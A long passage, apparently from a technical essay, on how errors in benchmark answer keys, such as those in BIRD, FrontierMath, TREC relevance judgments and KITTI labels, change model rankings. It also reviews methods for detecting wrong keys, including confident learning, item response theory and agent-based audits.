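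The rewritten questions are a bigger complication. Jin and Zhu changed the wording of 19 questions and the notes attached to 17, so some agents' scores changed because they were answering a different question. Two agents' published results show roughly how much this matters. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%, so the gap between them grew by 23 points. Questions where only the stored query changed added 8 points to the gap, and questions where the wording or notes changed, usually along with the query, added 18. CHESS also apparently lost marks on questions nobody had corrected, which narrowed the gap by 3 points, perhaps because agents do not give the same answer on every run.

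Jin and Zhu also re-ranked the agents using corrected queries but the original question wording. This ranking's correlation with the ranking after all corrections was 0.59 when humans corrected the queries and 0.73 when the AI agent did, so wording also affects the ranking. All of these comparisons use the fully corrected questions as the reference, so none measures how far correcting the keys alone would move agents from their original ranks.

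Contextual-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL, which led on the original questions, each lost 14 marks they had previously won, more than any other agent. Some of that loss is the winner's curse, which is strong on a test of 100 questions. The two agents may also have picked up the annotators' habits. Researchers use the development set for local testing and error analysis, and adjusting an agent until it does well on those questions can teach it to repeat the key's mistakes. The sample is too small to tell these explanations apart.

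### FrontierMath, where the order stayed similar

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a researcher several hours to solve. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, had mathematicians review every problem for correctness. Second reviews of a random subsample then found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these errors were real. On 12 June it released a corrected version and put the share at 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed from Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed from Tier 4, the hardest group. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems were faulty, including 19 of the 50 in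 Tier 4. The earlier reviewers had used a random sample, which prevents selection bias but doesn't keep reviewers from missing errors.

Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked similarly on the corrected version, though all scored higher. The newsletter gives no correlation, so neighbouring models may have swapped places. Models also helped find the errors, which could bias the corrections towards answers that models favour, although people reviewed the changes before release.

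Answer format probably explains much of the difference from BIRD. A FrontierMath answer is exact, often a whole number or a formula. If the key is wrong because its author made a slip in a long calculation, another solver is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong value. No model then gets marks on the problem, and the ranking is the same as if the problem had been left out.

Wrong answers in the key have little effect on the ranking of models that are far apart. Tiers 1–3 now contain 285 private problems. Suppose one model is truly 5 points better than another and they differ on 15% of problems. With a correct key, the better model comes first about 98% of the time. If 42% of the answers in the key are wrong and neither model ever matches them, it comes first about 94% of the time. The scores change much more. A model that is right on 87% of problems, which is what Claude Fable 5 scored on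 the corrected Tiers 1–3, would score about 50%.

### Why some rankings hold

FrontierMath and BIRD had similar shares of faulty items, so the error rate alone can't explain why only one ranking held up after corrections. The table also includes the word-sense test from the previous section, where a much smaller correction had a large effect.

| Comparison | Faulty or corrected items | Do the models share the key's mistakes? | Effect on the order |
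|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and ImageNot, nine networks | Unknown for ImageNot, but far more than in ImageNet | Rarely, with 1,000 categories | Identical |
| FrontierMath, before and after correction | 42% | Unlikely, because answers are exact values | Similar |
| BIRD, 16 agents on 100 questions | 48% | Some agents do | Correlation of 0.32 |
| Word senses, 2022 and 2026 keys, in Philippov and colleagues | 4.3% | One system does | Same order, but the lead grew by 4.7 points |

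#### Shared mistakes

In the word-sense test, the gap between two systems changed by more than the key's error rate, because correcting the key raised one system's score and lowered the other's. Wrong answers in a key distort a comparison most when they raise one model's score and lower the other's.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) shows both outcomes on the same data, though for a different kind of system. A semantic cache stores an AI system's past answers and reuses one when a new question is similar enough. The paper compared ways of deciding when to reuse an answer, using benchmark labels that mark each reuse as right or wrong. A blinded human review found that many labels were wrong for the most similar questions (similarity of at least 0.97). The labels often treated a reworded question as a different one.

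After adjusting for these errors, the paper again compared its main method with a simple similarity threshold at equal error rates, and the gap moved by at most about 0.2 percentage points on all three datasets. Both methods reuse the same answers for the most similar questions, so the wrong labels affect them equally. But the paper now attributes another of its results to the wrong labels. Raising the cut-off for automatic reuse from 0.97 to 0.99 had appeared to increase the main method's best lead from 1.42 to 5.18 points. The higher cut-off changes how the method handles the questions with the worst labels, so the errors no longer cancel out.

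Faulty questions can also change a ranking when the key is right. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules that educators apply when writing exams. The errors range from mild ones, such as numerical options out of order, to ones that can make a key indefensible, such as a question with two right answers. Models scored lower on questions with several writing errors. Dropping any questions reorders models a little, but dropping those with writing errors changed the ranking by more than chance would explain. The checker is only moderately reliable. On benchmark questions, the best of the 23 models tested as checkers agreed with human judgements 82% of the time, while calling every question flawless would have agreed 74% of the time.

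#### The error rate

When more of the key is wrong, a smaller difference in how often models match its wrong answers can overturn a lead. With 42% wrong, a difference of 1.4 percentage points is enough to cancel a true lead of 1 point. A ranking on a benchmark like FrontierMath therefore depends heavily on the models not sharing the key's mistakes. That could change if the same problems offered four options, because a plausible wrong option could lead some models to the same mistake as the problem's author.

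#### Close scores

Wrong keys matter most when models are nearly equal. In the 285-problem example, a model with a true lead of 1 point ranks first only about 64% of the time with a correct key, and about 59% of the time if 42% of the keys are wrong and no model matches them. With models this close, even a small difference in how often they match wrong keys can decide the order. Philippov and colleagues likewise argue that when leading systems are within a point of one another, a few percent of wrong labels determine which is ahead rather than just adding noise.

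The top of SWE-bench Verified has reached that stage. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the two leading entries each solve 396 of the 500 tasks and that six more are within 14 tasks of them. It tested 29 pairs of leading entries and could not establish an order for any of them, whereas earlier audits of other leaderboards could not do so for 11 of 40 pairs and 4 of 9 pairs. It also cites an automated audit that found problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing those tasks changed the rankings.

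OpenAI's audit found 82 flawed tasks, nearly six times the 14-task spread among the top eight entries. An entry 14 tasks behind the leaders could catch up by matching the wrong key on 14 more of the flawed tasks than they do, a difference of 17 percentage points in pass rate on those tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible, so a difference of that size is easily possible.

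## When the key was made by an algorithm or a model

Mistakes in the key distort a ranking most when some of the models make the same mistakes. That is likely when an algorithm or a model produced the key, because some of the systems under test will use the same method, the same training data or even the same model. A score on such a benchmark measures how often a system agrees with the key's source, so a more accurate system loses marks on the questions that it gets right and the source got wrong.

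### Agreement with the maker

Suppose a model answers every question in a benchmark and its unchecked answers become the key. If the model is right on 90% of the questions, 10% of the answers in the key are wrong. That model would score 100%, and a model that is always right would score 90%.

Model Y is unrelated to the maker. It answers 95% of items correctly, whether or not the maker got them right, and it matches the key on 5% of the items where the key is wrong. Its score is 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 5% = 86.0%. Model X is related to the maker, perhaps as a smaller model trained on the maker's answers. It is right on 92% of the items with a correct key and repeats the maker's mistake on 60% of the items with a wrong key, so it scores 0.90 × 92% + 0.10 × 60% = 88.8%.

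X's true accuracy is at most 86.8%. Its correct answers on the sound items contribute 82.8 points, and it can be right on at most the remaining 40% of the wrong-key items, which adds up to 4 points.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy on sound items | Match rate on wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A solver that is always right | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
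| Model X, a relative of the maker | At most 86.8% | 92% | 60% | 88.8% |
| Model Y, unrelated | 95% | 95% | 5% | 86.0% |

X scores 2.8 points higher than Y, although Y is better by at least 8.2 points. Y loses 14 points, 9.5 of them for correct answers.

X overtakes Y once it matches more than 32% of the wrong keys, so it does not have to be a near copy of the key's maker. An unrelated model with the same 92% accuracy on every kind of question could match at most 8% of them. The assumption that wrong keys are independent of the models' answers fails here because the mistakes come from a single source that X resembles. Even a successor to Y that answered every question correctly would lead X by only 1.2 points.

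### Locating a camera from a photograph

The clearest real case comes from visual re-localisation, which uses a photograph of an already mapped place to work out where the camera was and which way it pointed. People cannot mark a camera's position by eye, so dataset makers usually compute it with a reference algorithm. In *On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation*, Brachmann, Humenberger and colleagues (2021) tested whether the choice of that algorithm affects which method ranks first.

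Brachmann and colleagues used two popular indoor datasets, 7Scenes and 12Scenes. The algorithms that made the original keys line up the surfaces a depth sensor measures from one moment to the next. The researchers computed a second key for each dataset with structure-from-motion, which needs only ordinary photographs. It finds the same points in many pictures and adjusts the estimated camera positions until each point falls where the pictures show it.

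Neither key was clearly better. The structure-from-motion key fitted the points in the photographs more closely, and the depth key aligned the measured surfaces more closely, so each scored better on the quantity that its own algorithm minimises. The keys differ by centimetres, which is about the size of the usual tolerance. A photograph usually counts as correctly located if the estimate is within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees of the key.

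The table gives the percentage of 7Scenes photographs that each of six methods located correctly under each key. The intermediate key keeps the training photographs' original positions and adjusts only the test photographs' positions towards the structure-from-motion solution.

| Method | Original depth key | Intermediate key | Structure-from-motion key |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAC* with depth | 94.7 | 93.2 | 95.3 |
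| DSAC* | 82.9 | 90.3 | 97.8 |
| DenseVLAD+R2D2 with depth | 80.2 | 85.0 | 92.9 |
| DenseVLAD+R2D2 | 77.6 | 83.0 | 95.7 |
| hLoc | 76.8 | 83.1 | 95.7 |
| Active Search | 68.7 | 79.5 | 98.5 |

Active Search, a method nearly ten years old at the time, went from last place to first. Its score on the Pumpkin scene rose from 34.1% to 99.6%. Of the 15 pairs of methods in the table, 10 changed order, four kept the same order and one ended in a tie.

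The changes match how closely each method resembles the algorithm that produced the key. Active Search matches the same kind of image feature that structure-from-motion uses, and it gained the most. DSAC* with depth uses a neural network to predict a point in space for each pixel, then aligns those points with the depth measurements. It works most like the depth-based algorithms, and it gained only 0.6 points.

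Brachmann and colleagues retrained the learned methods on each key and rebuilt the maps that the other methods use, so switching the key changed both what the methods were built from and how they were scored. The intermediate key separates the two effects because it changes only the test positions. It cut the lead of DSAC* with depth over Active Search from 26.0 points to 13.7 but left the order of the methods almost unchanged. Scoring alone therefore accounts for a large part of the shift, but the full reversal required the new training positions or a larger change in the test positions. The training and test positions in the published dataset come from the same algorithm, so its users risk the full reversal.

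The result undermines the common beliefs that methods with depth data beat those without and that learned regression methods such as DSAC* beat feature matching indoors. Feature matching wins on the popular outdoor benchmarks, and researchers had attributed the difference to blank indoor walls and the size of outdoor scenes. Brachmann and colleagues point out that outdoor keys usually come from structure-from-motion, while indoor keys often come from depth sensors. They recomputed only indoor keys, so whether the source of the keys explains the outdoor results remains untested.

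They also doubt that a person inspecting the reconstructions would notice such small differences, and they see no general solution. They suggest publishing several keys, or comparing methods only with others that are equally close to the reference algorithm. A method that does well under every key is a safer choice than one that wins under a single key. Plain DSAC*, for example, came second under all three keys.

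### Relevance judgments written by language models

In research on search engines, the key is a set of judgments about which documents are relevant to each query. The best-known judgments come from TREC, a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its organisers pool the top results of all participating systems, and people judge each document. A typical task occupies about six contractors for two to four weeks, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024). Language models do the same work faster and more cheaply, and Microsoft's Bing has used them alongside human labellers for most of its offline measurements since late 2022.

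Soboroff, who works at NIST, objects that judging whether a document is relevant is the same task as retrieving relevant documents. If a model were the best available judge, developers would simply use it as the search engine. Once its judgments become the key, a better system must disagree with them somewhere, and each disagreement costs it marks. He calls the key a "ceiling on performance", by which he means that no system can measure as better than the maker. (This is not the same as the accuracy ceiling.)

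Soboroff accepts that the same logic applies to judgments written by people, but he replies that search engines serve people, so human judgment, unlike a model's, is a sensible ideal. He allows an exception for a model that knows more than the systems it grades, for example because it learned from human judgments on the same queries.

Soboroff's argument establishes a limit at the top of a ranking. A model may still correctly order systems that are all well below its own level, and defenders of model judging rely on this case. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), which Soboroff co-authored, tested it at TREC 2024. Nineteen teams submitted 77 sets of search results, called runs, for 301 queries. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the pooled passages through a tool called UMBRELA, and NIST's assessors independently judged the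 passages for 27 of the queries.

The model was more lenient than the assessors. For an average query, it marked 108 of about 330 passages as irrelevant, while they marked 172. Leniency need not change a ranking if it raises every system's score equally, and the two rankings agreed closely. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.89, so about 5% of the pairs changed places. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the model's judgments can replace the assessors' for measuring whole runs. The rankings came no closer to the fully manual one when people edited the model's judgments or judged only the passages it had not discarded.

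Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the same data. They argue that weak systems inflate the overall figure, because any judge can tell a very bad system from a good one. They also simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results before submitting them.

| Runs compared | Kendall's τ, runs as submitted | Kendall's τ, every run reordered by UMBRELA |
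|---|---|---|
| Best 60 of 75 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the best 20 runs as submitted, the model's judgments ranked about a quarter of the pairs differently from the assessors' judgments. In the simulation, the model's judgments reversed the assessors' order for seven of the ten pairs among the best five runs (τ = −0.40). Twelve of the reordered runs scored above 0.95 out of 1 by the model's judgments but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'.

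Using a model explains only part of the low figures among the top runs. The assessors fully judged only 27 queries, and good runs have similar scores, so chance alone would reorder some of them. Two teams of human assessors would also disagree more about the order of the best 20 runs than about the order of all 75. Soboroff cites a 1998 study in which different people's judgments left the order of systems almost unchanged, but that study compared whole rankings. Without the same comparison for the top runs, we can't tell how much of the drop to 0.51 comes from using a model.

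An experiment by Clarke and Dietz is harder to attribute to chance. Their team submitted a run designed to exploit an automatic judge, making it a deliberate version of Model X from the earlier example. The team pooled the results of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them and ranked them by grade. The run placed 5th by UMBRELA's judgments and 28th by the assessors'.

A search system that resembles the judge can also be good. Another run by the same team used a language model to reorder a baseline's results, and it rose from 9th place to 4th by the assessors' judgments. In the simulation, reordering by UMBRELA also consistently improved the runs by human judgment. Teams therefore have a legitimate reason to adopt the same models that write the key, and Clarke and Dietz expect human and model judgments to agree less as they do. An experiment at Google DeepMind supports this concern.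 In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that language-model judges significantly favour search systems that rank with language models, and have trouble detecting small differences between systems. They found no sign that the judges are biased against AI-written text.

Newer studies still report high overall agreement. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, compared language models' rankings of 15 search systems with a reference ranking. When systems were ranked by the precision of their first ten results, τ was 0.79 to 0.87, so about 7 to 11 of the 105 pairs were reversed. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports 0.90 to 0.93 for 16 systems on two other measures, or about 4 to 6 reversed pairs out of 120. These figures cover whole rankings, so they don't resolve the objection about the top of the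 ranking. They support using a model's judgments to separate good systems from poor ones, as long as none of the systems uses the judge itself.

### Labels taken from a database

In distant supervision, a program makes the answer key by matching sentences against a database. NYT10, the most popular test set of this kind, uses *New York Times* articles. Gao and colleagues had people label its test sentences and found that only 69.1% of the relations in the automatic labels were really in the text, and that the automatic labels contained only 33.9% of the relations the annotators found. *Active Testing* (2020) had earlier checked 400 random pairs of names from the test set and found 35 that the automatic labels wrongly recorded as unrelated.

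The missing relations penalise a system for correct findings that the database lacks, because these count as false positives. The superfluous ones can reward a system for knowing facts in the database that the text doesn't state. Gao and colleagues give the example "Arthur Schnitzler wrote a story set in Vienna". Schnitzler was born in Vienna, and a model that learned this elsewhere may answer "place of birth". The automatic label is also "place of birth", so the answer is marked correct even though the sentence doesn't mention his birth.

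The table gives four systems' scores on both sets of labels. A higher score means a system is better at finding relations without reporting false ones.

| System | Automatic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| RESIDE | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| RL-DSRE | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| PCNN with attention | 32.2 | 56.8 |
| BGWA | 31.0 | 47.8 |

RESIDE led on the automatic labels and came last on the human ones, 12 points behind BGWA. Gao and colleagues suspect that both systems overfitted, because both take the types of the two names as an extra input and so can learn which relation a pair of names usually has without using the sentence. RL-DSRE and PCNN also swapped places, but their scores were so close on both sets that the swap means little.

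The two columns are not exactly comparable, because the human-labelled set has 9,744 sentences, against 172,448 in the original, and merges some relation types. Gao and colleagues therefore also scored two models on the same items under both kinds of label. On the most confident predictions, BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, was well ahead of PCNN under the automatic labels but significantly worse under the human labels. Changing only the labels can therefore change which system looks better.

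### Object detection, where the makers were people

A model can also learn the habits of human annotators. An object detector draws boxes around the cars, pedestrians and other objects in a picture, and annotators have to decide which distant or half-hidden objects to include. In *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation...*, Klees, Heller and Rottmann (2026) scored the same detectors on the original human labels of four well-known datasets and on refined labels that Klees, Rottmann and others had made from scratch. At least 11 annotators checked each object in the refined set, which covers more objects than the original.

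The detector YOLOv8-L, trained on the original labels of the driving dataset KITTI, scored 77.7% on the original validation labels and 21.7% on the refined ones. Two other detector designs fell from 65.7% to 22.8% and from 73.5% to 24.3%.

Klees and colleagues also trained YOLOv8-L on pseudo-labels, which a program generated from a model's detections and human labels for a tenth of the images. This version scored 31.1% on the original labels, trailing by 46.6 points, and 28.2% on the refined labels, leading by 6.5 points.

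The detector had learned the first team's rules for what to label, and the original validation set applied the same rules, so much of its 46.6-point lead was agreement with that team. Its fall from 78% to 22% therefore does not mean that it stopped finding cars. The refined labels are more thorough, but they also follow one team's rules, and Klees and colleagues note that a fair comparison of two imperfect label sets needs a third, independent one.

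KITTI was the extreme case. On Cityscapes, another driving dataset, the version of YOLOv8-L trained on the original labels scored higher on both sets of labels. On Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, the version trained on pseudo-labels scored higher on both. Changing how the labels are made does not always change the ranking, but a benchmark's users cannot tell in advance whether it will.

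### Keys built from the systems' own answers

Some researchers build the key from the answers of the systems they are comparing. If most systems give the same answer, that answer becomes the "pseudo-gold" label. The researchers hope these labels are good enough to rank the systems, even though many of the labels are wrong.

In an early test in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues randomly marked documents from the TREC pool as relevant. The resulting ranking of systems broadly resembled the official one, but it made the best systems look like the worst. A later paper explained that, in one year's evaluation, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, compared with three for each irrelevant one, so agreement with other systems was a fair measure of quality. The best systems, however, found relevant documents that the others had missed, which counted against them in what Soboroff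 calls a popularity contest.

Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, tested more careful versions of the idea on ten programs that sorted documents into relevant and irrelevant. One version used expectation maximisation, a statistical method that estimates each program's error rates and the true labels together, giving more weight to programs that seem reliable. The other took each label from a randomly chosen program, scored all ten programs against the result, and averaged the scores over 1,000 repetitions. They then compared the estimates with scores based on 1,000 NIST judgments.

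The estimated scores were close to the true ones, with correlations above 0.9 for accuracy, precision and recall under either method. The rankings were much less reliable. Kendall's τ was between 0.60 and 0.72 for those three measures and about 0.3 for specificity, the share of irrelevant documents that a program correctly rejects. Expectation maximisation put 7 of the 45 pairs of programs in the wrong order for accuracy and 11 for specificity.

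One very poor program contributes a lot to the high correlation of scores. Its true accuracy was 37%, while five of the other nine programs were between 68% and 70%. Any method that places the poor program far below the rest will produce a high correlation, even if it orders the leading five at random. Weak systems similarly inflated the agreement at TREC 2024.

Expectation maximisation produced labels that agreed with NIST's judgments 69.2% of the time, while the best program agreed 70% of the time. A key no more accurate than the best system it grades has little power to identify that system. The expectation maximisation labels also ranked the program with the second-best specificity last.

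Expectation maximisation, in the form Jung and Lease used, assumes that programs make mistakes independently. If four of ten systems derive from the same parent model, they will share its mistakes, and the method may treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. The key would then again give X an advantage over Y, even though no single model wrote it.

Labels from crowd workers clearly improved the ranking on two of the four measures. When Jung and Lease scored the programs on these labels, τ for precision rose to 0.86, with only one of the 45 pairs reversed, and τ for specificity rose to 0.43. The labels made little difference for accuracy and recall.

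### Limits that need no key

Computer security has a problem similar to that of search engines, but its answers take more work to obtain. An analyst can need ten hours or more to examine one malicious program, so malware test sets often take their labels from antivirus products. One common method keeps only the files on which most products agree, which leaves out the hard cases and favours classifiers that behave like the existing products.

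Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021), in *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation in the Absence of Reference Labels*, avoid naming malware families. They group files that almost certainly belong to the same family, using a structural fingerprint that unrelated files very rarely share. A classifier that splits a group between two families must be wrong about some of that group's files.

Joyce and colleagues prove that this gives an upper limit on a classifier's accuracy. For each group, they find the family that the classifier assigned most often and count the files assigned to it. They add these counts, divide by the total number of files, and add an allowance for mistakes in the grouping, which they suggest setting at about 1%. For example, if the counts add up to 83,000 out of 100,000 files, the classifier's accuracy is at most 84% with the 1% allowance. A published accuracy of 95%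 would then look too high, provided the 100,000 files are typical of those the classifier is used on in practice.

The limit does not depend on any other classifier's opinions, so a better classifier isn't penalized for disagreeing with the antivirus products. But the limit can be far above the true accuracy. If the fingerprints put every file in a group of its own, the limit is 100% however accurate the classifier is. The method also cannot prove which of two classifiers is better, because a higher limit does not guarantee higher accuracy. Joyce and colleagues recommend using it only to compare closely similar classifiers, such as two versions of the same tool, and only after scrambling one classifier's output step by step and checking that the limit falls as the output gets worse.

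## Finding wrong keys and estimating the ceiling

Checking one hard question properly can take an expert hours, so auditors of large benchmarks usually let software choose which keys people check first. Most of this software looks for disagreement between the key and models' answers. A method's precision is the share of its flagged items that turn out to be faulty.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, built a method for data sorted into fixed classes, such as photographs of animals. It needs only the existing labels and a classifier's probabilities, and it has five steps:

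1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it give a probability for every class on the rest. Rotate the parts until every item has probabilities from a classifier that did not train on it.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives the class on items labelled with it.
3. Assign an item to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable. If none does, leave the item out.
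4. Count the items for each pair of given label and assigned class, and scale the counts up to the size of the dataset. The share of items on which the two differ is an estimate of *e*.
5. Rank the items by the probability of the given label minus that of the most probable other class, and send the lowest-ranked items to people.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs. A photograph labelled "fox" that gets 0.10 for fox and 0.85 for dog counts as a mislabelled dog. One that gets 0.25 for fox and 0.70 for dog counts as neither a fox nor a dog, although dog is its most probable class. If the classifier is overconfident about dogs, its threshold for dogs also rises, which helps offset the overconfidence.

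The method assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class. Annotators may confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but the method treats every photograph of a leopard as equally likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar. Annotators make more mistakes on blurred or unusual pictures, so the assumption is only roughly true. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that when the assumption holds, the method finds exactly the mislabelled items, even if the probabilities it uses are somewhat off.

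*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used an algorithm to flag likely label errors in ten test sets of images, text and sound. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, or a random sample of them in the two largest sets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with the original label. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, but 15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 90% for AudioSet, a set of sound clips. Flagging cut the number of items people had to check by as much as 90%.

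On ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, and the workers confirmed 2,916 of them as errors. Most workers preferred the classifier's label for only 1,428 of those. For the rest, they said the image matched both labels or neither, or they reached no majority, so many of the "errors" were pictures that no single label fits.

Confident learning suits classes that mean the same thing throughout a dataset. The letters of a multiple-choice test cannot serve as classes, because option B means something different in every question. Most tests of language models therefore need another method.

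### Comparing strong models with weak ones

Designers of school exams look for questions that weak students answer correctly more often than strong ones, because such a question usually has something wrong with it. Item response theory, a branch of statistics for analysing tests, makes this precise. In the version that matters here, the probability that a model matches the key on a question is

*P* = *L* + (*U* − *L*) × σ(*g*(θ − *h*))

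θ is the model's ability, *h* is the question's difficulty and *g* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows. *L* is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, for example by guessing, and *U* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. On a sound question *U* should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, strong models contradict it, and *U* falls towards 0.

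Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of several responses, and three are multiple-choice tests of maths and science. A panel of 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 answered the items.

Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which the stronger models did better, so that wrong keys would not distort the scale. With the abilities fixed, they fitted two curves to each item, one with *U* = 1 and one with *U* = 0, which can only fall as ability rises. They flagged an item if the falling curve fitted the models' marks better. Fitting *U* freely worked less well, because the fitting procedure sometimes converged on a poor solution. For one mislabelled item, free fitting gave *U* = 0.73, which looks only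 mildly suspicious, while the two-curve test flagged the item.

One flagged item is a request for a JavaScript function that returns two counts. The response marked as better in the key ends in `return (evenCount, oddCount)`, which in JavaScript returns only the second count. A model has to know JavaScript well to notice the error, so the strongest models are the most likely to be marked wrong.

Of the 874 items the test flagged, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong keys, leaving aside those with no single best answer. A much simpler rule, which counts how many of the ten strongest models miss an item, reached 91.5%.

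These percentages depend on judgments by GPT-5.4, because 20,000 items were too many to check by hand. It judged each key using other strong models' arguments for and against it. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a key as correct when the choice was a matter of taste. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel. Removing it barely changed the ranking of items, but GPT-5.4 and the other models may still make the same mistakes.

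The method needs many models. Precision among the top 100 items was 98% with the full panel, 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. It also wrongly flags some hard questions whose keys are correct. It flagged six of 165 items on GPQA, a science test written by experts, apparently because weak models guessed while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong option. This produces the same pattern of marks as a wrong key.

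Items on which every model gets the same mark can't distinguish strong models from weak ones, so Land and Bikel removed them before fitting the curves. They read the 27 items that every language model on the panel had failed and judged the key wrong in 22. In the other five, the choice of answer was a matter of taste. An auditor who uses this method should therefore check the universally failed items separately.

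The flagged items can also be used to measure *w*, the rate at which a model matches wrong keys, directly. In the tests of response quality, one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) matched 78% of the keys flagged as wrong, while its peers matched 38%. On a benchmark with 5% wrong keys, that difference raises its score by 2 points relative to its peers. The model may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, but its makers have not released the training data.

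### The "Fantastic Bugs" method

Truong and colleagues reach a similar test from a simpler assumption. Most leaderboards summarise a model by its average score, which makes sense only if the questions all measure one ability. Truong and colleagues prove that if the average captures everything about that ability, every question must follow the curve above with *L* = 0, *U* = 1 and the same sharpness *g*. The chance of a correct answer then rises with ability on every question, so models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other question right and should tend to have higher total scores.

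The method computes three statistics for each question and flags those that come out too low:

- the average correlation between the marks on this question and the marks on each other question;
- the scalability coefficient, which compares the question's links to all the others with what chance would produce;
- the correlation between the marks on this question and the models' total scores.

This takes about a minute on a benchmark of 1,000 questions if the models' answers have already been marked. Truong and colleagues tested it on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which human reviewers had already found invalid. All three statistics found invalid questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement among models, but each missed a different set. In a wider test, experts read the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks and confirmed that up to 84% of them were invalid.

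A sound question can also get a negative correlation if it tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark does not. The statistics don't show why a question was flagged, so reviewers need to know the subject. According to a Stanford AI Lab summary, a native speaker traced some faults in a collection of Thai exams to scanning software that had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three.

### Asking models about the key

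In the next group of methods, researchers ask models directly whether a key is right. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, studied four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. They put each item to four language models with four different prompts and used the average probability as the group's confidence. In one item, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016, and the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The stored label was "inconsistent", but the models' average probability for "consistent" was 0.98.

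Two of the researchers labelled every item where the group of models disagreed with the stored label, without seeing either answer. They sided with the models in just under half of these cases. Where the group's confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the stored labels were wrong. Larger groups found errors more reliably. Nahum and colleagues estimate that labelling with models costs 100 to 1,000 times less than labelling by people.

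Brunello and colleagues measured how much human work such a check saves. Gemma 4 labelled each formula in FOLIO's answer key as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposed a replacement where it detected a problem. It rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas. With this guidance, reviewers could make 90% of the formulas correct by reading fewer than 20% of them. They would have to read more than 76% in random order.

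Part of the saving comes from accepting the model's rewrites without checking them. Only 57.5% of the FOLIO formulas were correct to begin with, and reading 20% of them can raise that figure by at most 20 points. The remaining 12.5 points or more must come from formulas that the model rewrote and no person read, so those keys are machine-made.

### Agents that run the key

Reviewers miss some errors if they read only the question and the key. One question in BIRD asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The query in the key sorts the lap times, but the database stores them as text, so 11 minutes comes before 2 minutes. Jin and Zhu found that 152 of the 263 faulty questions in BIRD Mini-Dev had errors that a reviewer can find only by looking at the database.

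Their SAR-Agent, which uses OpenAI's o3 model, therefore tests each key by running small queries on the database. Each one checks one aspect of the stored query, and the agent uses the result to choose the next check. After at most 30 steps, it reports whether the question is ambiguous and whether the key is correct. Two of the four researchers then independently checked each reported error by running their own queries, and all four discussed any disagreements.

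| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 498 | 121 |
| Flagged by the agent | 274 | 79 |
| Confirmed by the experts | 228 (83%) | 70 (89%) |
| Average cost per question | $0.44 | $1.11 |

Running the agent on all of BIRD Mini-Dev cost about $220, so the experts' time probably cost more. SQL experts at the company Arcwise had earlier found 161 faulty questions in the same set by hand, and the agent found 138 of them (86%).

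### Why precision figures are hard to compare

A method's precision depends on how many keys are wrong. On BIRD, flagging questions at random would have been right 53% of the time, because that share of its questions was faulty. SAR-Agent was about 1.6 times as precise as that. On MNIST, confident learning was right only 15% of the time, but people confirmed errors in just 0.15% of the set, so it was about 100 times as precise as random flagging.

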